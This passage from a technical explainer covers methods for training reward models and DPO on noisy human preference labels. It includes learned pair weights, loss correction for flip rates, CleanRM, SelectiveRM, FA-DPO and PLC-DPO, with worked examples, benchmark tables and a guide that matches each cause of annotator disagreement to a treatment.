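The model assumes that all annotators use the same thresholds. If one person labels every small difference "slightly better" and another labels it a tie, the reward model learns a compromise between them. Small differences in how annotators use the scale may matter little, since moving every HelpSteer2 label by one level did no visible harm in the experiment by Afsharrad and colleagues. A tie also doesn't show whether both responses are good or both are bad, so the annotation form should include a separate question about this.

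### Learned weights

Instead of deciding whether a pair stays or goes, a developer can give each pair a weight and let training adjust it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, set the initial weights from the model's uncertainty and from disagreement between predictions. They then refine the weights by bilevel optimisation, which nests one training problem inside another. The inner problem trains a reward model on the weighted losses:

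Σ wᵢ × (−log σ(Δᵢ))

The outer problem changes the weights wᵢ so that the resulting reward model does better on a validation set. A pair gains weight when training on it improves the validation result.

A reward model with 12 billion parameters trained on 50,000 pairs scored 90.5% on RewardBench, matching models trained on much larger datasets. Language models trained with it won 61.2% of comparisons against baseline methods.

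If the same crowd labelled the validation set, the weights will favour pairs that share the crowd's biases. With a few thousand expert labels for validation, the method could instead favour the crowd labels that help predict an expert's choices. Even then, it could not correct a wrong label, because the weights cannot be negative. It could only reduce the pair's weight, and reducing it to zero is the same as discarding the pair.

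### Correcting the loss for known error rates

If a developer knows how often labels are wrong, a corrected loss can recover the clean loss on average without identifying a single wrong label. Let μ be the chance that the label favours B when A is right, and ν the chance that it favours A when B is right. Let ℓ(A) and ℓ(B) be the ordinary losses for labels that favour A and B. The corrected losses are:

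- Label for A: [(1 − ν)ℓ(A) − μℓ(B)] / (1 − μ − ν)
- Label for B: [(1 − μ)ℓ(B) − νℓ(A)] / (1 − μ − ν)

Pan and colleagues derive these by requiring the corrected loss to equal ℓ(A) on average when A is right and ℓ(B) when B is right. This gives two equations in two unknowns, and the solution is valid as long as μ + ν is below 1.

Suppose A is right and leads by 1, so ℓ(A) is 0.31 and ℓ(B) is 1.31, and both error rates are 0.2. The corrected loss for a label that favours A is:

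(0.8 × 0.31 − 0.2 × 1.31) / 0.6 = −0.02

For a label that favours B, it is:

(0.8 × 1.31 − 0.2 × 0.31) / 0.6 = 1.65

The label favours A 80% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, which is the clean loss. Without the correction, the average would be 0.51.

The price is higher variance. When both rates equal ε, the variance of the corrected loss on one pair is:

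ε(1 − ε)Δ² / (1 − 2ε)²

| Flip rate ε | Corrected loss, right label | Corrected loss, wrong label | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | 1.44 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 20% | −0.02 | 1.65 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| 30% | −0.44 | 2.06 | 0.31 | 1.15 |
| 40% | −1.69 | 3.31 | 0.31 | 2.45 |
| 45% | −4.19 | 5.81 | 0.31 | 4.97 |

The correction multiplies the variance of the ordinary loss by 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate. Random flips raise the number of labels needed on close pairs by the same factor. At a flip rate of 50%, the formula divides by zero.

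A large dataset averages out much of this variance for a fixed reward model, but the correction makes memorisation more dangerous. At a flip rate of 20%, the corrected loss for a label that favours A is −log σ(Δ) − Δ/3, which falls without limit as A's lead, Δ, grows. A network that memorises every label can therefore drive the training loss toward minus infinity, so the developer should use held-out pairs to decide when to stop training.

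Overestimating the flip rate causes a similar problem. If the true rate is 20% and the developer assumes 30%, even the average corrected loss on this pair falls without limit as A's lead grows. Underestimating the rate is safer because it only leaves part of the noise uncorrected.

The two error rates can differ, so the correction can deal with some systematic errors. Suppose A is always the longer response, and an expert sample shows that the crowd picks A in 40% of pairs where B is right, but picks B in only 10% of pairs where A is right. The corrected loss is then 1.2ℓ(A) − 0.2ℓ(B) for a label that favours A and 1.8ℓ(B) − 0.8ℓ(A) for one that favours B. Choices of the shorter response count for more, which offsets the crowd's bias. However, the rates probably vary by topic, so two numbers for a whole dataset are only a rough correction.

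### Why noisy labels don't reveal their own error rates

Suppose a very large crowd labels one pair, and 68% of the labels favour A. Perhaps 68% of people prefer A and no labels flipped. Perhaps 80% prefer A and 20% of the labels flipped, or everyone prefers A and 32% flipped. All three satisfy the flip formula:

0.68 = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Collecting more labels for the same pair would only confirm the 68%. Adding pairs doesn't help either if each has its own preference probability and flip rate, because each pair adds one equation and two unknowns.

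A developer needs an assumption or outside information to separate label noise from preference strength. If the flip rate is the same for every pair, and some pairs are so clear that everyone would agree on them, the share of wrong labels on those pairs gives the rate. Expert labels on a random sample give an average rate even if the rate varies between pairs. Methods that estimate a rate for each pair from noisy labels alone rely on stronger assumptions, such as a link between errors and response length.

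### Estimating rates with a small trusted set

CleanRM, a method by Pan and colleagues, is built for data in which single responses are rated good or bad. It uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate two error rates for every example, the chance μ that a good response is rated bad and the chance ν that a bad response is rated good.

A small network reads each response and predicts its two rates. The method uses them to convert each rating, r, into an estimate of the true one:

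(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

With both error rates at 0.2, a rating of 1 becomes 1.33 and a rating of 0 becomes −0.33. For a truly good response, these values average 1. The method then compares the converted ratings with the trusted ones using optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. The distance between two responses is small if their text and ratings are similar. Training adjusts the predicted error rates to reduce the total distance, and the reward model then trains on the corrected loss.

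*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* introduces SelectiveRM, which needs no trusted set. At each training step, SelectiveRM matches the reward model's predictions to the noisy ratings but leaves a chosen share of ratings unmatched, so they don't affect that step. These are the ratings that conflict most with the predictions for similar responses. Unlike a filter, SelectiveRM repeats this selection at every step, so an excluded example can return as the predictions improve.

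Pan and colleagues tested both methods on three datasets with simulated errors, reserving 5% of the data as the trusted set. The table shows R², the share of the variation in clean test ratings that each reward model explained. A negative value means the model predicted the ratings less accurately than always guessing their average would.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
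| Ordinary training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all examples | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| Full CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

CleanRM also had the lowest mean squared error on all three datasets, though other methods had a lower mean absolute error on each. On UltraFeedback, the benefit of more trusted labels levelled off at about 60% of the reserved set, or 3% of the training data. A language model trained with CleanRM's rewards scored 0.794 on a safety benchmark, compared with 0.665 for ordinary training.

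Pan and colleagues made the simulated errors depend on the response, so these results favour methods that estimate a separate error rate for each example. Pan and colleagues also treated the datasets' original ratings as clean, although these contain mistakes too. They list pairwise data as future work. The corrected loss carries over directly to pairs, but nobody has shown that the error-rate estimates would be as accurate.

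A more basic weakness of SelectiveRM is its assumption that correct ratings agree with those of similar responses. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* acknowledges that systematic errors could break this assumption. If a crowd overrates every long answer on some topic, the wrong ratings agree with one another, and SelectiveRM may exclude the few correct ones. CleanRM can detect such a pattern if its trusted set covers the topic.

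### Modelling flips during training

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a flip rate for each pair while training a language model with DPO. Their method, FA-DPO, builds the flips into the prediction instead of correcting the loss afterwards:

−log[(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ)]

When ε is 0.2, this loss never exceeds 1.61, and a label that strongly contradicts the model has little effect on training. For the mislabelled study question, which has a gap of −5.86, the size of the gradient falls from 0.997 to 0.008. If the estimated rate exceeds 0.5, training treats the label as reversed.

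A logistic model predicts ε, the probability that a label is flipped, from the length of the responses, their probability under the language model, and the score gap. Training first warms up this flip model, then alternates between updating it and updating the language model.

Xu and colleagues flipped up to 40% of UltraFeedback's labels and trained a 1-billion-parameter model. At 40%, FA-DPO ranked 70.8% of test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO and 54.1% for the best alternative. The test favoured FA-DPO because the flips were chosen by a logistic model that used the same kinds of features as FA-DPO's own. Xu and colleagues limited FA-DPO to length features to create some mismatch, but its predicted flip rates still followed the true ones closely. Without added flips, FA-DPO's accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 68.2% for ordinary DPO, but the win rate of its generated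 responses did not improve.

As the 68% example suggests, the theorems don't guarantee that the method can learn the correct preferences and flip rates together. Under one theorem, the method recovers the clean preferences if the flip rates are correct, and under another, the flip model converges if the preferences are already correct.

FA-DPO also can't represent a preference for long answers. Its length features are the average length and the absolute difference in length, so it assigns the same flip rate whether the label favours the longer or the shorter response.

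*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) weights three possible states for each pair's label: clean, flipped or tied. At each training step, it standardises the pair's DPO gap using a running mean and standard deviation. A high value raises the weight of the clean state, a low value raises the weight of the flipped state, and a value near zero favours a tie. The loss combines an ordinary DPO term, a reversed DPO term and a term that pulls the gap toward zero, in proportion to these weights. Training begins with ordinary DPO, and later corrections are strong only when one state clearly dominates.

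Across 57 combinations of dataset, language model and benchmark, the method won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, against 55.5% for the next best method. A published reward model judged most of these comparisons. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged responses to 200 prompts from one benchmark, the method won 56.75%, only slightly more than the closest competitor's 56.5%. In tests on a small model, reversing labels mattered more than recognising ties. The average win rate fell from 59.0% to 51.6% without the flipped state and to 57.6% without the tied state.

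The standardised gap can make a close pair look like a flipped one. If the average gap is 1 with a standard deviation of 1, a pair with equal scores gets a value of −1, which counts as evidence against its label. In one experiment, Cho and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels, but the flipped state received 26.5% of the total weight. Some of that weight may reflect errors already in the data. Ties never get the largest weight unless the developer's starting weights favour them. On MultiPref, the average tie weight was 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called ties and 0.081 for pairs on which all annotators agreed.

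The method also estimates which labels are wrong using the same model it is training, so an early mistake can reinforce itself. With 20% of labels flipped, a flipped pair had a higher flip weight than an unflipped one about 73% of the time. The weights are therefore useful for adjusting a loss but too unreliable for changing the dataset itself.

### Matching the treatment to the cause

A developer who has relabelled a sample and found out why annotators disagree can choose a treatment for each cause.

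| Cause | Treatment that fits | Why other treatments fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mistake | Relabel, or flip if the evidence is nearly unanimous | Smoothing leaves the label pointing the wrong way |
| Equally good responses | Tie label or a soft label of 0.5 | Flipping replaces one arbitrary label with another |
| Equally bad responses | Add a better response, or remove the pair | Neither label provides a good example |
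| Hard pair | Expert label or fact-check | More crowd labels repeat the error |
| Contested pair | Soft label from the crowd's split, or a stated policy | Flipping erases the minority's view |
| Unclear prompt or guideline | Clarify it and relabel | Weights can't show which reading an annotator had in mind |
| Conflicting guidelines | Record the guideline and train on each set separately | A soft label averages answers to different questions |
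| No settled preference | Low weight, or an "unsure" option during collection | A soft label turns a non-answer into a weak preference |
| Bias shared by the crowd, such as a liking for length | Two-rate correction based on an expert sample | Methods that look for inconsistent labels can reject the correct ones |
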